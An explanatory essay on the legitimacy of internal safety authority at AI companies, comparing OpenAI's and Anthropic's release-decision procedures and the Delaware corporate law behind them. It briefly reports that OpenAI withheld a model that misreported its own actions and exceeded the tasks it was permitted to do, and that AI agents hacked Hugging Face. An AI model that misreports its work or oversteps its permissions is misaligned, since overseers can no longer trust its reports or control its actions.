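# The legitimacy of internal safety authority in AI companies

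## What is internal safety authority, and what would make it legitimate?

Internal safety authority is the power of people inside an AI company to approve, delay, restrict or stop a model on safety grounds. The holder may be one executive, a group of senior staff who review test results, or a board committee. Companies usually set out this power in a frontier safety policy, their published rules for testing their most capable models and deciding whether to proceed. The first policy appeared in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve developers had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities.

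In a recent use of internal safety authority, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. In internal tests, the model had shown more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the task it had permission for without checking back. OpenAI had meant to build the model into ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, so it forgoes whatever the model would have earned while it waits.

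In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) approved of the outcome but still found it "incredibly worrying" that OpenAI was the one deciding. A reader replied that only whoever created the model can decide not to release it. This is partly right, since a firm may generally decline to sell what it has made. But the reply deals only with the company's standing towards outsiders. It does not explain why a head of safety should have the say inside the company rather than a head of sales, or why engineers who think the tests were wrong should accept the decision.

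### Four powers and three stages

Internal safety authority can mean several different powers, the weakest of which is the power to advise. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership decides whether to approve them, and can reject even a correct recommendation.

Someone with the power to require a test can at least make the company find out what it has built. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy gave this power to the executive in charge of the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer, who could order a full assessment of a model at their discretion. The power to delay goes further. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) described a board committee that can hold back a release until safety concerns are resolved. Someone with the power to stop can end a training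 run, cancel a launch or withdraw a model already in use, with no promise that the work will resume.

In practice these powers overlap. A required test that takes a month also causes a month's delay. A delay "until the risk is under control" may last a week or forever, depending on who judges the risk and whether anyone knows how to reduce it. A decision can also stop one activity but not a related one. OpenAI, for example, cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but, as Jackson notes, intends to keep using the same base model for later versions.

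The stage at which an internal safety authority can act matters as much as how strong its power is. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model can move to the next stage. During research, the company trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments. During internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work, and in external deployment, the company releases it.

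All four powers can apply at each stage. During training, a safety group might warn that a run is nearing a dangerous capability, order tests on a half-trained model, pause the run until monitoring is in place, or end it. During internal use, it might advise against giving the model access to company systems, require a trial on dummy systems, delay that access, or take the model away from staff. Before release, it might advise against the launch, require more tests, delay the launch, or block it.

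Who bears the burden of a safety decision depends on the stage at which it is made. Holding a release loses the company revenue and makes customers wait, while holding a training run delays colleagues' work. OpenAI tightened its training requirements in August 2026, after its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, on the time needed to bring runs into compliance: "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads". The hack also shows why a power that begins only at release may begin too late. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight.

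### Power, authority and legitimacy

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2022) defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same to you. Someone who can freeze a training run has this kind of power over the people whose work depends on it. Lazar writes mainly about computer systems that governments and platforms use to govern people, but he thinks any power over others needs to be justified, and that the requirements are stricter when the stakes are higher.

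Authority in an organisation usually means power that comes with a role and that other people there are expected to accept. Formal authority is the right to decide, as written in a charter, policy or contract. Real authority is effective control over what is decided, and it often lies with whoever has the information. A chief executive who signs off every release without understanding the test results has formal authority, but the person who writes the two-page summary of those results may have real authority.

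Neither tells us whether the power is rightful. That is the question of legitimacy, the moral standing of a power: whether its holder has the right to exercise it. Its opposite is arbitrary power, which the holder can use at will, without rules, reasons or effective challenge. (Readers who go to Lazar should know that he cuts the words more finely. He keeps "legitimacy" for how someone uses power and "authority" for who has the right to use it. The broader sense of legitimacy covers both.)

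Whether a decision was legitimate is a separate question from whether it was correct. Lazar grants that a good enough end could make it permissible to use power in the wrong way, or without the right to it, but he thinks other people would still have grounds for complaint. Jackson makes this kind of complaint about GPT-6.1 Astra, agreeing with the decision but objecting to who made it. Conversely, a safety officer with the right to decide may hold back a model that would have harmed nobody.

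Perceived legitimacy is the belief, among those subject to a power, that its holder has the right to exercise it. Staff may happily defer to a well-liked safety lead who has no mandate, and resent one whom the board properly appointed. Jackson expected some people to dismiss the Astra announcement as a stunt to excite investors. Such suspicion is weak evidence of whether the decision was rightful, but it could make the next decision harder to enforce.

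### How a company hands out power

In most companies, shareholders usually elect the directors but have little say over daily business. The directors form the board, which appoints the chief executive, can dismiss them, and is responsible for the company as a whole. Because the board meets only occasionally, it delegates some of its work to small committees of directors, with separate committees for accounts, pay and, at some AI companies, safety. The chief executive runs the company between meetings and delegates work to other executives, who delegate it to staff. Staff work under employment contracts and do what the people above them decide on most matters.

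At each step down this ladder, a body delegates a power, meaning that it grants the power but stays responsible for it and can usually take it back. Companies delegate safety authority in the same way. At Cohere, a developer that sells models to businesses, the chief executive has given the chief scientist the final say on whether a product is safe to ship. At the South Korean company Naver, a working group chooses which risks to raise, and the board or its risk committee decides.

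A safety lead's power is normally delegated, often by the same person whose plans the safety lead may need to block. This arrangement keeps somebody senior responsible for what the safety lead does, but a chief executive who delegates the power can usually take it back within days.

### Accountability

Companies often call themselves accountable, but it is hard to know what they mean. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, he distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a term of praise for people who behave openly and responsibly, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement in which a particular body can hold them to account. A company can claim the virtue for itself, but the mechanism requires at least one other party.

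*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an auditor or a parliament. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Suppose a safety lead has held a release for three weeks. She reports to the board's safety committee what she did and why. The committee asks whether the test was sound, whether a less disruptive safeguard would have been enough, and whether she treated this model the same way as the last one. It then passes judgement, which may lead to praise, a reversal of her decision, or the loss of her post.

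Scholars disagree about whether the last part belongs in the definition, and some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens argues instead that the possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody ever uses, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" because forums also reward people, and because an ombudsman with no formal power to punish can still be very good at getting wrongs put right. The forum does not have to impose the consequence itself. Auditors, for example, expose waste and leave it to parliament to act.

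This definition is demanding, and much of what AI companies call accountability does not meet it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds accountability measures in all twelve policies, but it counts public disclosure among them. Bovens treats disclosure as at most a precondition for accountability, because no particular forum has to scrutinise what the company publishes. He classes consulting experts or staff before a decision as participation, because accountability concerns what someone has already done.

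He also notes that a forum can use a veto as its consequence. A safety group that can block a launch is therefore itself a forum, since the product team explains its plans to reviewers who question them and may refuse. The reviewers then need a forum of their own. He adds that a forum need not be the body that delegated the power. Courts and professional associations hold people accountable without having appointed them, so a safety lead could in principle answer to someone other than the chief executive.

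### Six working tests

Lazar's standards for rightful power and Bovens's account of accountability supply most of what one needs to judge a particular arrangement. Six tests cover the ground:

1. Authorisation: somebody entitled to grant the power has granted it, and those subject to it can find that out.
2. Known rules: the holder acts within set limits and by standards that people could have learned in advance, and treats like cases alike.
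3. Competence: the holder understands the models, the evidence and the hazards well enough to judge them.
4. Reasons given: the people affected learn why, in enough detail to disagree.
5. A way to challenge: they can take their disagreement to someone able to change the decision.
6. An accountable holder: the holder must explain their conduct to a forum that can question them and impose consequences.

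Authorisation has to be public so that people who are given orders can check it. Lazar imagines a town that picks a hundred special constables at random, tells only the constables, and keeps no record. The next morning, one of them orders you to pick up some rubbish. You have no way of checking her claim, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her authority. A safety lead whose power rests on a private understanding with the chief executive is in much the same position the first time a colleague refuses to comply.

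Competence is on the list because a holder who cannot understand the evidence can only guess when making decisions about other people's work. But Lazar denies that competence alone confers a right to rule, and he seems correct, because knowing more about pathogens than your colleagues does not give you authority over them. Giving reasons also has limits, since a full explanation might include details that would help someone build a weapon. One answer is to share a fuller version with a smaller group of staff, as Anthropic committed to do in its 2025 policy.

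These tests can be met to varying degrees, and someone else might draw up a slightly different list. They are also easier to pass than Lazar's standard, because he grounds the right to govern in democratic authorisation, which a company board cannot supply by passing a resolution.

A decision can pass some of the tests and fail others. Suppose a company's policy allows its head of biosecurity, who has spent twenty years in infectious disease laboratories, to hold any release for thirty days. She holds a model and tells the product team only that it is "a safety matter". She has authorisation and competence, but she has given no real reasons, and the team has nothing it could challenge. Suppose the chief executive then overrules her in a careful memo to all staff, with an invitation to appeal to the board. This decision does well on reasons and challenge, but it fails on competence if the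 chief executive cannot interpret the laboratory results.

The result for GPT-6.1 Astra is also mixed. OpenAI publicly stated its reasons and gave some detail about the tests. Authorisation is harder to judge, because Rai's report quotes the head of safety systems but does not name whoever made the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, which the company has since set out to rewrite, that would have been the chief executive or someone they had designated.

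### Too weak, or answerable to nobody

A safety body can fail by being too weak to restrain the company. Management can ignore its advice, understaff it or dissolve it. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that, the month before, OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says that the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whether or not the report is right, management can generally abolish a body it created by delegation. Companies also have reasons to weaken a safety body. Jackson points to the money in having the best model on the market, and to competitors who may welcome a rival's delay.

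If a company tried to restrain an unchecked power by giving its safety lead the final word and making her impossible to remove, her power would be unchecked too. She could halt any project because of an honest mistake, too much caution or a grudge, and nobody could make her explain why. Meanwhile, her colleagues would sit idle and customers would go without something useful.

The two failures are hard to fix together because the tools overlap. The power to reverse a safety lead's decisions or dismiss her helps make her accountable, but an impatient chief executive could use the same power to get rid of her. Bovens observes that the forum holding someone to account need not be their boss, which suggests a partial solution. The board, or somebody outside the company, could hold these powers instead of the chief executive. Whether this works depends largely on how much the new forum itself wants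 the launch, and on whether it knows enough to question her rigorously.

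## Who can delay or stop a model at each company?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, both publicly describe how they decide whether a model goes ahead. At each company, specialists gather the evidence and senior executives make the decision. The board oversees the executives, but most models can go ahead without a board vote.

People can easily mistake a safety lead's right to recommend for a right to decide until the chief executive disagrees with her. It also matters what happens when she doesn't respond. If a model cannot launch until she signs a form, it waits while she is ill, but if it launches on Friday unless she objects, it launches even when she is too ill to review it.

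### OpenAI

OpenAI published the first version of its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. A month earlier, its board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he had returned within five days. According to CNN's *OpenAI says its board has final say on safety* (2023), the company's leadership would decide whether to release a model, and the board could reverse the decision. Under the framework, a preparedness team would rate a model's risks as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release only models that scored medium or lower once safeguards were in place, and could continue developing only those that scored high or lower.

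In the latest full edition of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with a "High" capability, such as giving serious help with a cyberattack, until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model with a "Critical" capability needs such safeguards during development too. These commitments depend heavily on who judges whether the safeguards are sufficient.

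At OpenAI, safety staff first test the model and report on what it can do and how well the safeguards work. Under the process announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of leaders from different parts of the company, reviews those reports, judges how much risk remains and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or their delegate can overrule the SAG, even when it is unanimous.

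The staff who test OpenAI's models are now closer in the organization to the researchers who build them. After its safety chief Johannes Heidecke left in 2026, OpenAI put the safety department under Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish newspaper report. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineers a say much earlier in model development, product design and launch decisions. He may be right, and an early objection is usually easier to act on than a late one. But the SAG now gets the evidence from a department whose head is also responsible for research.

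The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a board committee above OpenAI's executives, can delay a release. OpenAI said in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that its leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major releases. The committee would hold the power to delay "along with the full board", which leaves some doubt about whether it can act alone. OpenAI did not require the committee's consent for a release, so the model goes out if the committee says nothing. The committee is also briefed by the executives whose decisions it is checking, which OpenAI partly made up for by promising it regular technical reports and contact with the safety and security teams.

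The stage reviews that OpenAI described in November 2026 set a stricter default, since an unreviewed model stays at its current stage. The role of the company's senior safety bodies in these reviews is less certain. OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. That wording would allow a team to complete a required review without the SAG seeing it.

OpenAI's strictest published default applies to work already under way. The company's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that watch for unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. When the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, who have thirty minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects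 them to pause the activity.

At OpenAI, doubt is enough to stop the work, and on-call staff stop it rather than senior executives. The rule covers reinforcement learning (a kind of training by trial and reward) and evaluations in which the company's stronger models use tools. For Astra, it covers all use with tools. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. OpenAI has not said who may restart an activity after a pause.

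Anyone who can change the rules can also remove a default like this one. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI has published more about how it changes a companion document, its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. The SAG, the head of preparedness, the general counsel and several other executives may propose changes, and the legal department runs the process. OpenAI presents important changes to the SSC and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight", and publishes its reasons within thirty days. It does not name anyone who has to approve these changes.

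In 2024, by contrast, OpenAI said that the SSC would approve a planned framework for model launches. A committee that must approve new rules has more power than one that only sees them. But the two statements concern different documents, so the change in wording does not prove that OpenAI reduced the committee's power.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* is similarly vague about releases. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level unless it adds safeguards that bring the risk down. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved" for further development, internal use or release. OpenAI does not say in this document who approves it, and refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more detail. It does commit to drawing on the SAG's recommendations to record why it considers the risk acceptable and what might make that judgement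 out of date, which would at least give anyone who later questioned a release a document to start from.

### Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate and whether plans for development or deployment can proceed. They receive a Risk Report and reviewers' comments on it. The report describes the dangers of the company's models, what the company has done about them, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report, then colleagues look for weak methods and missing evidence, and trusted outsiders usually comment too.

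Afterwards, they send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose financially disinterested trustees elect most of the board. The comments are useful because a director might otherwise never learn that the company's own experts had disagreed.

Anthropic's policy requires both the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) to approve the report, so on a plain reading either can block it. The policy has no rule for what happens if they disagree. But the RSO is an employee, and may find it hard to hold out for long against a chief executive who wants to launch.

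Risk Reports come out every three to six months, so some launches fall between them. In those periods, the RSO approves relevant development and deployment decisions. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of the new one. If only staff use the model, Anthropic has thirty days to publish after deciding that the risks are significantly higher than before, and employees may have been using the model for weeks by then. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic must discuss whether the original decision still seems reasonable. This review may improve later decisions, but it happens too late to stop the original one.

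Anthropic also reviews models before staff begin to use them, and its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on this process. Another section contains Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. It is hard to know how much weight to give Claude's review, since Claude is the kind of system being assessed.

Anthropic's board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to proceed. Anthropic uses this term for the argument that a model would add little to a danger that already exists. For example, if a new model could help a small team make a dangerous pathogen, Anthropic might argue that the model adds little danger because a competitor already sells one that gives the same help. If either the board or the trust doesn't respond, the decision is delayed.

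The policy does not specify who judges whether the argument played a major role, but it makes the RSO responsible for judgement calls about how to interpret the policy. The RSO may therefore end up deciding whether a decision they helped make needs higher-level approval.

Outside reviewers can comment on a Risk Report but cannot block it. Anthropic has to commission a review only if the report covers a model that has passed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information a safety researcher would consider important. The LTBT can also request a review, and it approves the choice of reviewers. But the reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board does, and Anthropic gives them thirty days to comment. The chief executive and the RSO have ordinarily already decided by then. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the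 board and the LTBT consider the report.

The chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the LTBT. Anthropic must publish the new version, with a list of the changes, by the day it takes effect. About once a year, Anthropic pays an outside party to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026.

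### How Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

The largest change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) came with version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. The original policy of September 2023 grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, which became stricter as models became more capable. Under that policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI.

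The pledge was never quite absolute. In the May 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised that if a model needed stronger safeguards that the company could not introduce at once, it would act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. But its duty did not depend on its competitors' behavior.

Since version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic has published one list of what the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risks low and another of what it plans to do itself. It says it cannot commit to following the industry list unilaterally. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

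Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem, in which each developer would like everyone to be careful but may lose out by being careful alone. The danger to the public depends on what all the developers do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

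Anthropic had also come to think that it could not usefully list, years ahead, every safeguard a future model would need. It now asks for a strong argument that the model is safe, based on any combination of safeguards and evidence. This is a reasonable response to uncertainty, but it makes a breach of the policy harder to prove, because the strength of an argument is easier to dispute than whether a company has installed a particular safeguard.

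Anthropic still has two duties to delay, both for models that pass the threshold for automating AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or will soon have one, can make the same case, it must delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither duty covers a close race with a careless competitor, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the change.

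The two duties do not yet bind Anthropic in practice. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had not found that any current model passes the threshold, but that it may reach the threshold soon.

Anthropic remains free to pause when no rule requires it. In April 2026 it reworded the policy to make this clearer (Anthropic, 2026), and the current text says the company would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company later moved the start of training for its next model from November to January.

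This freedom is of limited use to an RSO whose chief executive does not want to pause. Under the old policy, the RSO could point to a missing safeguard and the rule that applied as a result. Now the RSO has to persuade the chief executive that the risk outweighs the benefit, and the chief executive can object that a pause could let a competitor catch up.

Two months before the change, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) had criticised this kind of reasoning. It found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, and warned that the practice could weaken standards across the industry. Suppose each of five developers may release any model that adds little to the risk from the others' models. Once the least careful developer releases a dangerous model, the other four can follow, and each can truthfully say that it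 made little difference. The developer with the weakest protections then sets the pace, the outcome Anthropic wanted to avoid, even though nobody has paused.

Anthropic can reply that it has made the argument harder to use. The board and the trust must approve its use, and the company must publish how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. But these requirements govern only how Anthropic decides, so it could follow all of them and still release a model that it would have had to hold back under the old policy.

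A pledge that a company would abandon under pressure is worth little, and Anthropic deserves some credit for announcing that it was changing its pledge before it needed the change. But it gave up a rule that employees and outsiders could have held it to, and offered fuller explanations instead. They may now learn more about why the company went ahead with a model, but they will find it harder to predict whether it will go ahead with the next one.

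OpenAI's April 2025 framework similarly lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

### The two procedures compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who gathers the evidence? | Safety staff | Internal subject-matter experts |
| Who recommends? | The SAG | The experts draft the Risk Report, and colleagues comment on it |
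| Who decides? | The chief executive or someone they designate | The chief executive and the RSO |
| Who can delay or reverse the decision? | The board can reverse it, under the 2023 framework. The SSC, with the full board, can delay a release | The policy gives the board and the LTBT a veto only when marginal risk analysis plays a major role |
| Who hears about it? | Leadership briefs the SSC on major releases | The board and the LTBT, promptly after approval. At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report |
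| What does silence do? | A missing stage review or an unresolved critical alert holds up the work. Silence from the SSC lets a release through | A missing approval from the chief executive or the RSO blocks the Risk Report. Silence from the board or the LTBT blocks it only when marginal risk analysis plays a major role |
| What does disagreement do? | Leadership can overrule the SAG | Either executive can apparently block approval, but no rule settles a dispute between them |
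| Who can change the rules? | For the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal department runs the process and the SSC sees important changes | The chief executive and the RSO propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the LTBT |

The RSO has the stronger position on paper, because the SAG only recommends while the RSO shares in the decision. But OpenAI has the clearer emergency rule, since its teams can stop a run without first proving that it is dangerous.

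### Other developers and the December 2025 scores

An outsider would struggle to fill in a table like this for most other developers. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, examined the frontier safety policies of twelve developers. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important steps, including a pause in development. It was also unclear who made the final decision or had a veto. A company that promises only that it "may consider" a pause can refuse a safety lead's request for one without breaking its promise.

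The study scored each policy against 65 weighted criteria and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 judgements. The criteria came from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

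The median score for governance was 20%. The researchers calculated that a company matching the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 75%, and this gap of 55 percentage points was the largest in the study. The same company would score only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, against a median of 17%.

The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, but that some methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI may not exist yet. This seems plausible, since a company can write down who can stop a launch without any scientific breakthrough.

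One criterion was whether the company had an executive dedicated to risk. Anthropic scored 75% for its RSO. Microsoft, Cohere and G42, an Emirati developer, scored 25% each for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. The other eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, scored zero. A zero means that the published policy does not give a particular executive the job of managing risk, so a colleague or an outsider cannot tell from it whom to hold responsible. Someone at Google DeepMind or Meta may still be able to stop a model, since some executive presumably approves each release.

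Seven of the twelve also scored zero on internal audit, an in-house team that checks whether other departments follow the rules. Without such a team, a board may have to rely on the people who run the safety process to tell it whether the process works.

The percentages deserve some caution. The researchers acknowledge that scoring involves subjective judgement and that they looked at what companies had written, which may differ from what the companies do. They also checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Their benchmark came from an earlier proposal led by Siméon Campos, one of the study's authors. Weighting the criteria differently would change the numbers.

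A company's total score can reveal little about any one power. Cohere came last overall, even though it is one of the few companies to state plainly who makes the final decision on whether a product is safe to ship. The scores are also out of date for the two companies with the most detailed procedures. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* five months after the scores came out, and Anthropic earned its 34% when its policy still contained the pledge to pause.

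## Where does the power come from in law, and who can take it back?

A frontier safety policy sets out who makes decisions about a model, but company law determines whether that person can keep the power. A board's powers depend on the law of the state where the company is incorporated. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs their boards' powers.

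### From the board to the safety team

Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who do. The main exception is that the certificate of incorporation, the charter a company files with the state, can give some of the board's powers to someone else. According to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*, shareholders have to consent to some major transactions, but the board generally makes business decisions. Whether to launch a model is normally a business decision, so shareholders cannot order a launch or a pause.

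Shareholders can, however, replace the directors. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove a director at any time without giving a reason. If directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need a good reason ("cause") unless the charter provides otherwise. If the charter lets one class of shares elect a particular director, only that class votes on removing that director without cause.

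Section 141(c) lets the board delegate its full authority over a subject to a committee, so a safety committee could block a launch in the board's name. The committee cannot amend the bylaws, the company's internal rulebook, or decide matters that the law reserves for a shareholder vote. If the board created the committee by resolution, a majority of directors can normally abolish it by another resolution. Directors can act without a meeting only if they all consent in writing, so a safety-minded director can force a meeting by withholding consent but may still lose the vote.

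Only directors can sit on a board committee, so a group of senior staff such as OpenAI's SAG cannot be one. Staff get their power through the company's officers. Under section 142, the bylaws or a board resolution set the officers' titles and duties, and officers serve until they resign or are removed. If the board appointed a safety executive and defined her duties, the chief executive may have to ask the board before dismissing her. If the chief executive hired her and gave her a title, he can take the title away himself. American employers can generally reassign or dismiss staff below officer level without giving a reason, unless a contract or statute prevents it.

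Safety staff have some indirect influence through section 141(e), which protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or carefully chosen experts. A board that launches a model against its safety lead's written advice cannot rely on her report for protection, and would need to find a credible expert who disagreed with her.

### The duty to oversee

Directors who delegate safety work still have a duty to oversee it. Lawyers call a claim that directors failed in this duty a Caremark claim, after a 1996 case about a health-care company. Shareholders normally bring it as a derivative suit, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company.

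The shareholders must show bad faith, which is much harder than showing a mistake. The directors must have known they were not doing their jobs or have ignored red flags (Goodwin, 2019). The shareholders can argue that the directors never tried to set up a system for monitoring the risk, or that they had one and consciously disregarded it. The complaint must also include specific facts, before the shareholders can question anyone under oath. Mondaq (2021) quotes a judge who called such claims "possibly the most difficult theory in corporate law" on which to win.

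*Marchand v. Barnhill*, decided by the Delaware Supreme Court in 2019, shows when a claim can survive a motion to dismiss. A listeria outbreak linked to ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people. The company's managers reported to the board on general operations and could choose whether to mention food safety. According to an article on JD Supra, the court held that this was not enough when compliance was "essential and mission critical". The directors had to make a good faith effort to set up a reasonable monitoring system at board level. Jones Day (2019) did not think the decision greatly changed the law, because directors already had a duty to make that effort.

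Boeing's shareholders brought the same kind of claim against its directors over two fatal crashes of the 737 MAX. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let most of the case proceed. She found that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the board had no reporting system for airplane safety and had not responded properly to red flags, including press reports about the crashes, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021). The court was willing to infer that no evidence in the directors' favour existed if the documents Boeing handed over contained none, as Weil (2021) notes. The case later settled for $237.5 million, according to another article on JD Supra, so no court decided whether the directors had breached their duty.

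A company that sells little except AI models depends on their safety much as Blue Bell depended on clean ice cream. But food and aircraft makers work under detailed safety regulation, and Delaware courts have been slower to punish directors for taking business risks than for ignoring legal duties. A court might therefore treat a decision to release a risky but lawful model as a business judgement. The new frontier AI statutes could make that harder to argue, because they turn some safety practices into legal duties.

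Even if the duty applies, a board can satisfy it without giving anyone a veto, by receiving regular safety reports and responding to serious warnings. That is a good reason not to let executives choose what a safety committee hears. But directors who study a warning and honestly decide to launch anyway have probably done their duty. A derivative suit also seeks to recover the company's losses, so shareholders may have little to recover if a release endangers strangers and makes the company richer.

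In January 2023, the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, have a duty of oversight. The case concerned sexual harassment at McDonald's and the conduct of its former head of human resources. Officers must make a good faith effort to gather information within their own area and report red flags upwards. The court later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had responded to the problem. A safety executive who is legally an officer could face a claim for deliberately hiding a dangerous test result from the board, but the ruling doesn't give her the power to stop a launch.

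### What a public benefit corporation changes

OpenAI's main business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's board could therefore delay a profitable model for the public's sake without having to argue that the delay would eventually benefit shareholders.

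The law permits this choice much more readily than it requires it. A director satisfies the duty by making an informed, disinterested decision that is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". One board could delay a model for six months while another released a similar model tomorrow, and both could meet that standard.

Under Section 365, directors also owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. If a company promises to protect humanity, members of the public cannot sue its directors for failing to balance that promise against profit.

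Under section 367, only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company can sue to enforce the balance. For a company listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. In October 2025, a 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion and a 2% stake about $10 billion, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). A stock-market listing would therefore let far more people sue, but still only investors, who would not necessarily want more caution. A shareholder could equally argue that the board had given profit too little weight.

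Shareholders who own enough shares can therefore enforce a PBC's safety mission in court, and even those with fewer can bring an oversight claim. Customers, neighbours and employees cannot use either route unless they are also shareholders. A safety team also cannot sue over advice the board ignored. Any of them might have a separate claim, such as for personal injury or breach of contract, but they would be enforcing their own rights, not the company's mission.

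### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

The public has a better-placed representative at OpenAI because a charity controls the company. OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charities that operate or hold assets there.

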